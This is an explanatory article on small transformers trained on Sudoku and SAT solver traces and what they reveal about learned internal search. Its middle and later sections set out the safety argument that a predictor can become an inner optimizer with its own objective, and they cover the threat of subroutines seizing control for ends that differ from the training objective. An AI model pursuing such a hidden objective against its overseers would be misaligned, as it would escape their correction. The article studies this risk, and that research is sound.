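# What Sudoku and SAT solvers trained on solver traces show about learned internal search

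## Sudoku, SAT and learning from a solver's steps

A solver trace is a record of the steps a program takes to solve one problem. Since 2024, several research groups have trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict these steps. Many of these networks can solve Sudoku puzzles and logic formulas that were not in their training data. It is less clear whether they contain a search procedure that they could reuse on other problems or only a collection of narrow deduction rules. The answer is relevant to an argument in AI safety that a large model trained to predict goal-directed agents will develop a goal-directed optimizer inside it.

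Sudoku and SAT (Boolean satisfiability) are both constraint problems, which consist of a set of variables, a list of values that each variable may take, and rules that exclude some combinations. A solution gives every variable a value without breaking any rule. Checking a proposed solution is quick, but finding one can be very slow. SAT is NP-complete, and so is Sudoku once the grid can grow to any size, which means roughly that no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time. These problems are useful for research on neural networks because a program can generate millions of examples and check every step of an answer.

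### Sudoku and its basic deductions

The standard Sudoku grid has 81 cells in nine rows, nine columns and nine 3×3 boxes. Some cells start with digits, called clues, and the task is to fill the rest so that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. A proper puzzle has only one solution.

Solvers usually keep a candidate set for each empty cell. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, define it as the digits that do not yet appear in the cell's row, column or box:

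cand(r, c) = {1, …, 9} \ (digits in row r, in column c and in the box of cell (r, c))

A cell is a naked single when its candidate set has one member. For example, if an empty cell's row already holds 1, 2 and 3, its column holds 4, 5 and 6, and its box holds 7 and 8, only 9 is left. A hidden single, which is a little harder to spot, is a digit that only one empty cell in some row, column or box can still take, even if that cell has other candidates. If the three empty cells of a row have the candidate sets {2, 5}, {2, 5, 7} and {2, 5}, the 7 must go in the middle one. Both are deductions, meaning that the constraints and the current partial solution force the step without a guess.

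Experienced players know further rules. In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) took their training data from a solver with seven strategies. Only two of these, the naked single and the hidden single, write a digit into the grid, while the other five remove candidates. In a naked pair, for example, two cells of a row have the same two candidates, so those digits must go in those cells and can be removed from the rest of the row. A removal may turn another cell into a single, and a solver often has to chain several removals before it can write a digit.

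Shah and colleagues started with a public collection of 3 million puzzles and kept the 1.9 million that their solver could finish using the seven strategies alone. The remaining third or so need a guess or a cleverer rule. Even these need little guessing. Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025) found in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* that naked and hidden singles plus one well-chosen guess are enough to solve about 99.8% of randomly generated puzzles. Sudoku therefore requires much deduction and relatively little search, and a network could solve many puzzles with rules alone.

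### SAT and unit propagation

In SAT, each variable is either true or false. A literal is a variable a or its negation ¬a. A clause joins literals with "or" (∨), and a formula joins clauses with "and" (∧). A satisfying assignment gives the variables values that make at least one literal true in every clause, and the problem is to decide whether one exists. Most of the experiments use 3-SAT, in which each clause has at most three literals.

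The basic deduction in SAT is unit propagation. Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, describe it as a way of shrinking the formula under a partial assignment:

1. Drop every clause that already contains a true literal.
2. Delete the false literals from the clauses that remain.
3. If a clause now has a single literal, make that literal true, and start again.

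The repetition matters because each new value can shrink other clauses to a single literal. If a clause loses all its literals, no assignment of the remaining variables can satisfy the formula.

Sudoku's naked and hidden singles are both instances of unit propagation. One can write a Sudoku as a SAT formula with 729 variables, one for each statement of the form "this cell holds this digit". The requirement that a cell hold some digit is a clause of nine literals, and once eight of them are false, unit propagation makes the ninth true, which is the naked single. The requirement that the digit 7 go somewhere in a given row is also a clause of nine literals, and unit propagation on it yields the hidden single.

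### Backtracking and DPLL

When no deduction applies, a solver has to guess. In depth-first search, it picks a value for one variable and follows the consequences until it reaches a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction it backtracks, which means it undoes the latest guess and everything deduced from it, then tries another value. If no value is left, it goes back to the previous guess. Solvers differ in how they choose what to guess. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026) uses a simple method for some of its training data, taking the first empty cell and trying the digits in ascending order. Kniazev and Fijalkow's solver picks a cell with as few candidates as possible, which keeps the number of wrong branches low.

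Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland developed DPLL in the early 1960s. It combines backtracking with unit propagation, making every available deduction before it guesses. Pan and colleagues use a version with five rules: propagate a forced literal; guess a value for an open variable; after a contradiction, return to the last guess and reverse it; report "unsatisfiable" if a contradiction arises and no guess is left to reverse; and report "satisfiable" once every clause has a true literal. The procedure always ends with the right answer.

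A small formula with three variables shows all the kinds of step:

(¬a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c) ∧ (a ∨ b ∨ c)

| Step | Action | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = true | Guess | Every clause has at least two open literals, so none forces a value |
| 2 | b = true | Deduction | In (¬a ∨ b), only b can still be true |
| 3 | c = true | Deduction | In (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c), only c can still be true |
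| 4 | Undo a, b and c; set a = false | Backtrack | Both literals of (¬b ∨ ¬c) are false |
| 5 | b = true | Guess | (¬b ∨ ¬c) and (b ∨ c) remain, and neither forces a value |
| 6 | c = false | Deduction | In (¬b ∨ ¬c), only ¬c can still be true |

Every clause now has a true literal, so a = false, b = true, c = false is a satisfying assignment. At step 3 the solver could instead have used (¬b ∨ ¬c) to set c to false, and the contradiction would then have appeared in (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c). Setting a to false in step 4 was not a guess, because the solver had already ruled out a = true. If b = true had also failed, the solver would have set b to false, and another contradiction would have proved the formula unsatisfiable.

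The table also illustrates what "state" means: the current partial solution and what remains possible. After step 4, a is false and two clauses are left to satisfy, (¬b ∨ ¬c) and (b ∨ c). A solver that had started with a = false would be in the same state, so the same values of b and c would complete its solution. The failed attempt with a = true stays in the written record but doesn't affect which values work.

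This trace takes only ten tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes) when written as training text. Pan and colleagues number the variables, put a minus sign before false ones, and put the letter D before a guess. The example becomes D 1 2 3, then a marker for backtracking, then −1 D 2 −3 SAT.

Harder formulas produce longer traces, and in the worst case the length grows exponentially with the number of variables. In practice, deduction keeps traces far shorter than that. Pan and colleagues constructed a transformer's weights to carry out DPLL and proved that it needs at most p·2^(p+1) steps on formulas with p variables. In tests with 4 to 20 variables, no trace exceeded 8p·2^(0.08p) tokens. For 20 variables, the proven bound is about 42 million steps, and the observed limit is fewer than 500 tokens.

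Industrial SAT solvers extend DPLL by working out which earlier guess caused a contradiction and jumping back to it, past any guesses in between. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) generate their training traces with a solver that makes such jumps.

### Learning to predict the next step

A language model of this kind assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares this prediction with the token that actually follows in the text and adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. For a trace with tokens x₁, x₂, … the quantity to minimise is

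L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens that the solver wrote. Kniazev and Fijalkow, Shah and colleagues, and Pan and colleagues all leave the puzzle itself out of the sum, so that the network does not spend effort on predicting clues. Training on solver traces in this way is trace imitation.

The loss rewards the network for giving high probability to the solver's next token, whether that token is a deduction or a guess that will fail. It has no term for solving the puzzle. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) point out in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* that a model trained on traces with errors learns to make the error before it corrects it.

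The kinds of step also differ in what a network must do to predict them. It can predict a deduction by recognising a pattern in the current state, but to predict a backtrack it has to detect a contradiction and, in most formats, work out which guess to reverse. Some guesses cannot be predicted with certainty. For example, Kniazev and Fijalkow's solver breaks ties between cells and between digits at random, so a network can at best spread its probability over the tied options.

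Even deductions often come in no fixed order, since several cells may be singles at the same time. Giannoulis and colleagues therefore minimise −Σ log pᵢ over all valid next moves, where pᵢ is the network's probability for move i, instead of using the term for one move alone. This loss is lowest when the network spreads its probability evenly over the valid moves, so training no longer favours the order in the solver's trace. In their experiments, the network learned the rules faster with this loss.

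A forward pass is one run through the network's layers, and it produces one next-token prediction. The number of layers is fixed, so the network uses as many for an easy step as for a hard one. The Sudoku networks of Shah, Giannoulis, and Kniazev and Fijalkow each have eight layers. To write a whole solution, the network chooses a token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text.

Chain of thought is the practice of having a model write intermediate steps before its answer. Each token the network writes becomes input to all later passes, so it can spread a long computation over hundreds of passes and keep the intermediate results in the text, whereas it would have to produce a direct answer in a single pass. In SAT, the chain of thought can be the solver's trace, which records the guesses, deductions and reversals up to the final verdict.

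### Three kinds of training data

Training sets for these networks are of three kinds: final answers only, steps in the solver's order without dead ends, and full traces with dead ends.

A network trained only on final answers is given the clues and then the completed cells, in an order unrelated to how anyone would solve the puzzle. Shah and colleagues tested this with cells in reading order, from top left to bottom right. The network has to give the digit for the first empty cell immediately, even though a solver might need to fill thirty other cells first.

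Their main experiment used the same digits in the order the solver found them. The text contains only positions and values, without the candidate sets or the strategies that removed candidates. Each cell takes three tokens, for row, column and digit, so the network learns where to look next from the first two and what to write there from the third. Changing only the order took the network from solving few puzzles to solving most. Shah and colleagues had already excluded every puzzle that required a guess, so every step in this data is a deduction.

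That is not true of all data without dead ends. Qin and colleagues took full search traces and cut everything that did not lead to the solution. In one of their examples, the solver starts with five forced placements and then gets stuck. It guesses 1 for a cell in the top row that could hold 1 or 6, and 3 for another that could hold 3 or 9. For a third cell it tries 6 and then 8, and both end in contradiction. It then returns to the second cell, replaces the 3 with a 9 and completes the grid. The shortened version puts the 1 and the 9 directly after the five forced placements, as if these two digits were also deductions. A network trained on such text must sometimes predict a correct digit that the solver could reach only by trial and error.

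Full traces keep the failed attempts. Qin and colleagues' version of the same puzzle includes each guess with its alternatives, the cells that ran out of candidates and the reversals. Giannoulis and colleagues mark where the rules are exhausted, number the guesses by depth and write a dead-end token before each new attempt. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024) compares clean and messy data outside constraint puzzles, using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. One model was trained on optimal solutions and another on search records that include failures.

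A trace depends on the solver as well as the puzzle. In *Library of Layers (LoL)*, five strategies solve each Sudoku, and each produces a trace with its own notation and order of moves. Formats also differ in how much they leave for the network to work out. Kniazev and Fijalkow's traces contain only placements and a few markers for branches, so the network has to derive the candidates itself. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), each line of the trace names a cell and lists its remaining candidates, with a special token when none are left, and one variant inserts a summary of the solver's state about every 512 tokens. In Phua and colleagues' system, an outside program carries out unit propagation and exposes any contradiction, so the network only chooses the next guess or decides to backtrack. A correct solution from this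 system is evidence of how well the network controls a search, but is little evidence of whether it can make the deductions.

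## The argument from prediction to an inner optimizer

Correct outputs often don't show whether a network is searching or applying rules, since both can produce the same next step. The safety argument depends on this difference because it is about the computation inside a trained model and what that computation optimizes for.

### Optimizers and general-purpose search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. This definition depends on the system's internal structure, so good results alone don't make something an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but the person who designed it did the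 searching, and the cap itself runs no search.

Gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training, is an optimizer because it searches possible weights for ones that give a low loss. The trained network may not be an optimizer itself, and Hubinger and colleagues think image classifiers generally are not. But a network could learn to run a search, for instance by predicting the outcomes of several plans and picking the best. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", though "inner optimizer" is the more common name. Both terms refer to the whole network and do not imply a smaller agent inside it.

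If training produces an inner optimizer, the objective its search uses can differ from the base objective, which is the loss or reward the programmers chose for training. Nobody chooses the search's objective, because training keeps whatever worked on the training data. Suppose a program learns to navigate mazes to reach a door, and every door in training is red. It could end up searching for doors or for red things, and its behavior would look the same either way until it met a blue door. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called the difference between the loss function and the objective a model learns to follow one of the main distinctions in "Risks from Learned Optimization".

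A Sudoku network behaves as if its goal were to complete the grid, whether or not it represents that goal internally. Hubinger and colleagues call a goal inferred from behaviour a behavioral objective, and they note that even a bottle cap arguably has one.

The argument also needs a definition of general-purpose search. John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, defines it as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. Its key property is that it can be retargeted. For example, a route-finding algorithm accepts any start and end point on its map. A general-purpose search does not have to solve every possible problem.

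Wentworth was arguing against a common picture of search as producing complete candidate plans and throwing out the bad ones. A person planning a trip to the grocery store usually looks for a free slot in their calendar first, because time is the tightest constraint, and then chooses a shop near wherever they will be. SAT solvers also save most of their effort by using constraints to narrow the options, since unit propagation can rule out a huge number of assignments without trying any of them.

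In a comment on Wentworth's post, Oliver Sourbut objected that the definition is too broad because it seems to include inverting a matrix to fit a line to data, which computes the answer directly. He reserves "search" for processes that propose options and weigh them. A network that solved Sudoku by deduction alone would not be searching in Sourbut's sense. It would not meet Wentworth's definition either, because it would accept only one kind of problem.

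### The six premises

No single work sets out the whole argument from prediction to an inner optimizer. Put together from its various sources, it has six premises:

1. **The predicted process searches.** The training text comes from something that generates alternatives, tests them and chooses by the result, such as a person making a plan or a program solving a formula.
2. **Accurate prediction requires computing what that search computes.** A model cannot reliably predict the chosen step without working out, in some way, why it was the right one to choose.
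3. **Training finds the search procedure rather than many shortcuts.** Gradient descent arrives at one general method instead of a large collection of rules for particular patterns.
4. **The procedure runs inside the network.** The alternatives and the tests are in the activations and not only in the text that the model writes.
5. **The procedure accepts new problems and goals.** It works on more than the kind of problem that the training text was about.
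6. **The procedure serves an objective that the model itself holds.** The model uses the search for an end of its own, beyond predicting what another agent would do.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an inner optimizer does not require premise 5. A network that searched internally for Sudoku solutions, scoring them on a goal represented inside it, would meet the definition even if it could do nothing else, but it would be harmless. Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about optimizers whose objectives and procedures carry over to the real world, which requires the search to be general.

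Their paper mainly discusses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards. It also suggests that inner optimizers could plausibly appear in generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other, and that optimization might in principle arise in any sufficiently expressive learned system. One reader of the online version commented that it did not seem to cover supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, and thought that a predictor trained on sufficiently diverse data could also become an inner optimizer. Next-token prediction is a form of supervised learning, so applying the argument to language models extends it beyond the case that the paper worked out.

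The extension affects premise 6 most. Reinforcement learning rewards a program for reaching goals, so having an internal goal can directly raise its score. A predictor lowers its loss by matching the text, including its mistakes, and the goals in that text are those of whoever wrote it.

### Why prediction might require search

The best-known statement of premise 2 is in Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He asks the reader to imagine predicting the next word of all the text on the Internet, and argues that the difficulty of this task is not limited by the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it. His example is a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. Whoever made the list could easily pick two primes and multiply them, but a predictor is given the product first and has to factor it. No fast way to factor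 large numbers on an ordinary computer is publicly known. Predicting a text can therefore take more computation than writing it. Shah and colleagues' network faced a small version of this problem when it had to give Sudoku solutions in reading order.

The example of the primes is about perfect prediction, which no model achieves. A model can fail on every such list and still have a low average loss. A reply to Yudkowsky's post argued similarly that GPT-4 is nowhere near the best possible loss, and that reaching its actual loss is probably much easier than doing what humans do at a human level. On this view, premise 2 holds only for the parts of the text where training has reduced the error.

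Premise 2 also does not specify the method. Yudkowsky himself concludes that it would be surprising if GPTs thought like humans, since their task is different and, he argues, harder. A person can predict how a flint handaxe will chip without behaving like a handaxe. Similarly, a network might get the result of a solver's search by a method the solver never uses.

The amount of computation premise 2 requires depends on the format of the solver trace. Most steps of a full trace require only a short calculation, but when a trace omits the dead ends, as Qin and colleagues' shortened traces do, a single digit can depend on the outcome of a whole search.

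### Why training might find search

The two main arguments for premise 3 both come from Hubinger and colleagues. The first is that search generalises better. Simple rules are enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe, so a network can learn the game without learning to search. Chess and Go have far too many positions for such rules, and the strongest programs of 2019 combined a trained network with a hand-written tree search. To play equally well without that search, a network would plausibly have to learn something like it.

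They illustrate the point with a small model. It measures optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend them on tuning the network for each situation, or on building a network that contributes x bits of its own search whenever it runs. If building such a network costs f(x) bits, the best choice is

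x* = argmax over x of (P − f(x))/N + x

The first term is the budget left for tuning, divided among the N situations. The second is not divided, because the network can apply its whole search to any situation. Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) = x². With 10 kinds of situation, the best choice is 5 bits of search and about 998 bits of tuning per situation. With 100 kinds, the best choice is 50 bits of search and 75 of tuning. With 200, search takes the entire budget.

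Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. One is that the effort of building a search, f(x), is much the same in every environment. A commenter on the online version objected with an example from SAT. The general problem is hard, but it becomes easy if every clause has at most two literals (2-SAT) or at most one literal without a negation (Horn-SAT). A method built for such a special case can take far less effort than a general one. An author replied that the effort would vary somewhat, but that the amount of optimization a task needs would usually vary more.

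Sudoku raises another difficulty for the model. A training set may contain millions of puzzles, but they don't each need a completely different policy, because they all have the same constraints and the rule for a naked single is valid in every one. There may be only a few kinds of situation that need different policies, and in that case the model favours tuned rules.

The other main argument is based on compression. Training tends to produce simple networks, and a search procedure can be a very short description of complicated behaviour. For example, a method for solving any maze can be shorter to write down than the route through one long maze. Hubinger and colleagues infer that a strong enough bias towards short descriptions could produce a general maze solver even if training included only a single maze. Wentworth describes a mechanism behind this bias. If a behaviour depends on fewer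 parameters, more parameters are free to vary, so a larger share of possible weight settings produces that behaviour and training is more likely to reach one of them.

### Objections to premise 3

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, argues that the compression argument uses the wrong measure of simplicity. The usual measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given behaviour, and it ignores how long the program takes to run. By this measure, shuffling a list at random until it is in order is an excellent way to sort it, because the program is very short, even though it is extremely slow. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is valuable, and Vendrov suspects that this makes search look more natural than it is.

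Deep learning starts from a fixed amount of computation. Vendrov gives the example of a network with at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training optimizes the weights to give the best approximate answer within these limits. Computation used to compare candidates is unavailable for better rules, so the result may well be what he calls "a diffuse bundle of heuristics". Hubinger and colleagues had already suggested that a penalty on running time would disfavor inner optimizers. The objection has some force for the Sudoku networks described earlier, which have eight layers for each prediction.

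Vendrov allows that a preference for simplicity could still lead to search in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes, where there may be no good shortcuts. He also limits his claim to search in the narrow sense of evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best. Gradient descent might still select for systems that represent a goal without searching, as a thermostat does when it compares the current temperature with the desired one and acts on the difference.

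Wentworth replied that search need not be slow, because there are general ways to generate heuristics. One is to ignore some of the constraints, solve the easier problem that remains, and use its solution as a guide. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which indicates where to look first. He also argued that search is recursive. Getting from Los Angeles to Seattle includes getting from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and a procedure that accepts any pair of cities can solve both problems. A network that had to solve many subproblems would therefore benefit from a search that it could retarget.

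These arguments partly persuaded Vendrov. In a comment under Wentworth's post, he wrote that he now considered inner search algorithms substantially more likely, despite the computation they require. He accepted the point about general heuristics, but thought that recursion mattered only in recurrent networks, which can run the same layers repeatedly, and not in transformers. He still rejected the compression argument because, in his view, gradient descent favours small weights, not short descriptions. He argued that if large models had short descriptions, researchers should have been able to shrink GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but in practice they could only shrink it to about half. Lucius Bushnaq replied that small weights and short descriptions may be roughly equivalent kinds of simplicity, and that a network can have many unused degrees of freedom even if no single parameter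 can be deleted.

Neither side offered a direct measurement. In another comment, Vendrov wrote that he knew of no explicit evidence that a search with a simple objective is less complex than a bundle of heuristics when both are encoded in a network's weights. He found the idea intuitive if complexity means something close to Kolmogorov complexity, and wanted to see someone test it.

A commenter on the 2019 paper had gone further than Vendrov and claimed that heuristics alone are enough for any level of performance. The commenter expected that, with enough capacity and training, a very large collection of learned rules could play chess well without a tree search. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, is relevant because its trained network can choose moves with the tree search switched off. One of the paper's authors believed that the network alone played at about the level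 of an International Master. He suspected that it was already doing some search internally and would have to do more to match the full program.

Another commenter answered with a game designed to defeat heuristics. Two players start with an empty string and take turns adding the letter A or B. After each turn, the string's SHA-256 hash replaces it. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows a useful pattern connecting input and output. Player 1 wins if the first bit is 1 after ten turns. A player can play perfectly by calculating the whole tree of moves, which takes 2,046 hashes.

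Since that game always starts from the same string, a network could in principle memorise it. The commenter therefore proposed a one-player version that starts from a random string. Any sequence of ten letters has about an even chance of winning, and the only known way to check whether it wins is to compute its ten hashes. A player who tests a few sequences will almost always find a winning one, but a player who relies on rules of thumb will win about half the time.

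The defender of heuristics accepted the example and restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks, without yet knowing how to define "realistic". The game shows that some tasks reward only search, but not that gradient descent would find the search. SHA-256 scrambles its input in 64 rounds, so ten hashes take 640 rounds, each of which depends on the one before. A network with a few dozen layers would probably fail to learn to compute them in a single forward pass, and would then have neither a search nor useful heuristics.

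Sudoku and SAT cover much of the range between tic-tac-toe and the hashing game. A solver with good rules needs little guessing in Sudoku, but SAT includes much harder cases. A hash function is a fixed sequence of logical operations, so one can write even the one-player hashing game as a SAT formula.

People seem to mix the two methods. A participant in the 2019 discussion described a child learning a logic puzzle. At first she used trial and error with a lot of backtracking. With practice she recognised solutions earlier, sometimes at first sight, until the levels became harder and she had to go back to trial and error. *Clarifying mesa optimization* predicts a similar mixture in neural networks. It predicts that inner optimization will improve gradually as models become more powerful, and that it will look like a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like abilities instead of a clean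 tree search. It also predicts that when a general model such as GPT-3 plays chess, most of its decisions come from highly refined heuristics. If this is right, premise 3 is a matter of degree, and experiments should measure how much of a network's success comes from each method.

### From a search procedure to a model with a goal

Even if training finds a search procedure, premise 4 requires that procedure to run inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues think that the ability to store intermediate results makes inner optimizers more likely, because it gives a model more time to compute. A language model can store results in the text it writes, but then part of the search may take place in that text, where people can read it.

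The 2019 paper's most direct argument from prediction to optimization concerns modelling humans. People often act as optimizers, so a system that predicts them has to reason about optimization. Hubinger and colleagues argue that such a system could probably reuse the same machinery to optimize for itself. They add that a model might be able to predict people only by running something much like human judgment, with motives that favour one choice over another. Applied to a SAT solver instead of a human, the argument becomes the claim that a network that can predict the solver's choices has the machinery to solve problems of its own.

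Readers of the online version distinguished two ideas. A model might simulate human judgment as a source of information, or it might become a human-like reasoner with human-like goals because that is a good way to predict a human. The second possibility directly implies an inner optimizer. One participant took this argument seriously but called it pretty speculative and thought it probably did not apply to most training objectives.

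Another reader objected that a model which uses optimization machinery to make predictions contains an optimizer but is not itself one, because the model as a whole controls when the machinery is used and for what. An author replied that a system which has learned all of this machinery can use it for any purpose. Even if it can, premise 6 says that the model actually has an objective of its own, which requires further evidence.

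One reason for doubt is that the goals in a prediction may belong only to the agent being predicted. A comment on Yudkowsky's post quotes the pseudonymous writer janus, whose essay *Simulators* calls any model trained to predict a dataset a simulator. Such a model can generate the behaviour of an agent with goals by repeatedly sampling from its own predictions. When it continues a chess game from White's side, it represents White's aim of winning, and it can represent Black's a moment later. A network trained on solver traces could likewise represent the goal of completing the grid as a fact about solvers, and use it only to predict the next token.

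Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject the dangerous conclusion for models trained to imitate humans. They answer six arguments that such a model could cause human extinction, including one from Hubinger and colleagues' paper and one Yudkowsky made in 2023. They find that most of these arguments describe a subroutine inside the imitator taking control of the imitator's behaviour for the subroutine's own ends. The six premises are not enough to establish this, because a model that holds an objective and searches for ways to achieve it will go on imitating if the objective is to predict accurately. For a takeover, the objective also has to differ from accurate prediction, and the difference has to affect what the model does.

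A popular objection to the argument is that language models merely predict the next token and so cannot have goals. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* replies that this confuses two levels of description. It argues that humans are predictors at the level where AIs are next-token predictors, since human brains predict the next piece of sensory data. The reply is sound, because a training objective does not determine which algorithm a network learns. For the same reason, the reply does not support premises 3 to 6.

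The argument could also fail at premise 6, but that would not by itself make AI systems safe. One participant in the 2019 discussion expected that capable models would not divide neatly into an objective and a set of abilities, so no single goal would explain their behaviour in new situations. Such models might be safer or more dangerous than inner optimizers. A model can also apply its skills competently to the wrong end without explicit search, and some researchers who doubt that powerful systems will be optimizers in the 2019 sense still expect this problem.

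### Which premises puzzle experiments can test

Researchers who train networks on solver traces can tell whether premise 1 holds, because they wrote or chose the solver and know whether it searched and at which steps. They can also remove the search from the data and compare networks trained with and without it. Shah and colleagues removed it by keeping only puzzles that seven strategies can solve.

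Experiments can test premise 2 by varying how much of the solver's work the network is given. If a network fails when it has to predict a guessed digit directly but succeeds when the trace includes the failed attempts, then the prediction depended on the result of the search, and the network could not compute that result in one pass.

Puzzles are most useful for testing premise 3. A search procedure and a set of shortcuts give the same steps on familiar puzzles but can differ on larger or harder ones, and a program can generate as many of these as an experiment needs. Researchers can also inspect small networks directly with linear probes, which test whether a fact can be read off the activations, and with ablation, which removes part of the network to see what it contributed. In an early online discussion of whether GPT models might become inner optimizers, one participant suspected that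 the models would lean towards heuristics, and suggested training them on problems with little structure, where backtracking is among the best methods known, moving gradually from easy instances to hard ones. Experiments with SAT traces come close to this proposal.

The same tools apply to premise 4 if the experimenters separate what the network computes from what it reads in its own earlier output. They can test premise 5 by giving a trained network a different kind of puzzle or a different goal. A failure would be weak evidence about large models, though, because most of these networks were trained on only one type of problem.

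Premise 6 is the hardest to test with puzzles. Every trace in a typical training set comes from a search for a valid solution, so a network that has the goal of finding one and a network that only predicts solvers will usually output the same steps. To tell them apart, an experiment needs cases where the token that best predicts the solver differs from the token that best helps solve the puzzle. Solver traces contain some of these cases, because a solver sometimes makes a guess that the clues already rule out.

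## Search in the written steps and search inside the network

When researchers report that a model trained on solver traces has learned to search, they may mean that it makes deductions in a workable order, writes out guesses and retracts those that fail, or compares alternatives in its activations before it emits a token. Premise 4 requires the last of these, since the search must run inside the network.

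Shah and colleagues trained their Sudoku network only on ordered deductions. Finding the next forced cell takes skill, but the network never has to try a digit and reject it.

In written search, the alternatives and dead ends appear in the tokens, as in Qin and colleagues' full traces, while in internal search they stay in the activations. Suppose a cell could hold 1 or 6, and the 6 leads to a contradiction several steps later. A network with internal search would rule out the 6 internally and write the 1, which would look like an ordinary deduction. A reader therefore can't tell internal search from ordered deduction using the text alone. Guesses and reversals in the text also don't show that the network compared alternatives internally.

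### Applying the distinction

A program that only repeats unit propagation can finish many Sudoku puzzles without searching, because the constraints force every step. Unit propagation becomes part of a search when the program applies it to a guess, for example by provisionally writing a 6 in a cell and rejecting it if the consequences lead to a contradiction. Evidence of unit propagation inside a network therefore indicates internal search only if the network applies it to values it has not committed to.

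A lookup table of solved boards gives perfect answers without searching, because whoever compiled it already did the search. But a table cannot explain success on new problems when the training set covers only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. Pan and colleagues trained each of their networks on 500,000 formulas, while there are more than 10^56 different 3-SAT formulas with only six variables.

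A fixed rule that produces the next step from the current text can search if a program applies it in a loop to its own output. In DPLL, for example, each application of the rule makes a deduction, makes a guess or reverses a guess. The loop tries alternatives and abandons those that fail. This search depends on both the loop and the text, and it happens over many applications of the rule rather than within one.

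A network could also search in a single pass, without any loop. It could have a separate group of units for every possible assignment, check all the assignments against the formula in parallel, and output one that satisfies every clause. This would clearly be internal search, because the network would generate candidates, score them and choose by the score. It would need few layers but many units, with 16 groups for four variables and more than a million for 20. A fixed number of layers therefore limits internal search but doesn't rule it out, and for very small formulas even complete enumeration might fit.

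### How little one pass has to do

Pan and colleagues proved that for any p and c, some transformer with seven layers and five attention heads per layer can decide every 3-SAT formula with at most p variables and c clauses. Its parameter count grows roughly with p². It carries out DPLL in at most p·2^(p+1) written steps, which is equivalent to 2^p attempts of 2p tokens each.

This bound describes one procedure, not the difficulty of 3-SAT itself. The exponential-time hypothesis is the conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported.

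An attention head scores each earlier token and returns an average of information from those tokens, weighted towards the highest scores. In the first four layers of the construction, such heads locate the end of each clause, the start of the current attempt and the latest guess. They also help add up the literals in each clause and in the current attempt, producing one vector for each clause and one for the assignment. Each vector has 2p coordinates, one for each of the p variables and one for each negation, with a 1 for each literal present and a 0 elsewhere. With the coordinates in the order a, b, c, ¬a, ¬b, ¬c, the clause (¬a ∨ b) becomes (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0).

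The fifth layer does the logic using dot products. The dot product of two such vectors is the number of coordinates where both have a 1. Let E(C) be the vector of a clause, E(A) the vector of the assignment, and N(A) a vector with a 1 for every literal that the assignment has not made false. Three checks are then enough:

- If E(C)·E(A) is at least 1 for every clause, each clause contains a true literal and the assignment satisfies the formula.
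- If E(C)·N(A) is 0 for some clause, all the literals of that clause are false and the assignment contradicts the formula.
- If E(C)·N(A) is 1, the clause has only one literal that can still be true. If that literal has no value yet, unit propagation makes it true.

The four-clause formula used earlier to illustrate DPLL gives these values of E(C)·N(A):

| Clause | a true | a and b true | a, b and c true |
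|---|---|---|---|
| (¬a ∨ b) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (¬b ∨ ¬c) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (a ∨ b ∨ c) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Next token | b | c or ¬c | Backtracking marker |

When a and b are true, one clause forces c and another forces ¬c. A contradiction is unavoidable, but no clause is false yet, so the forward pass does not detect it and the network writes one of the two literals. That makes one of the clauses false, and on the next pass the network detects this and writes the backtracking marker. A network that computed one deduction ahead in its activations could have backtracked a step earlier.

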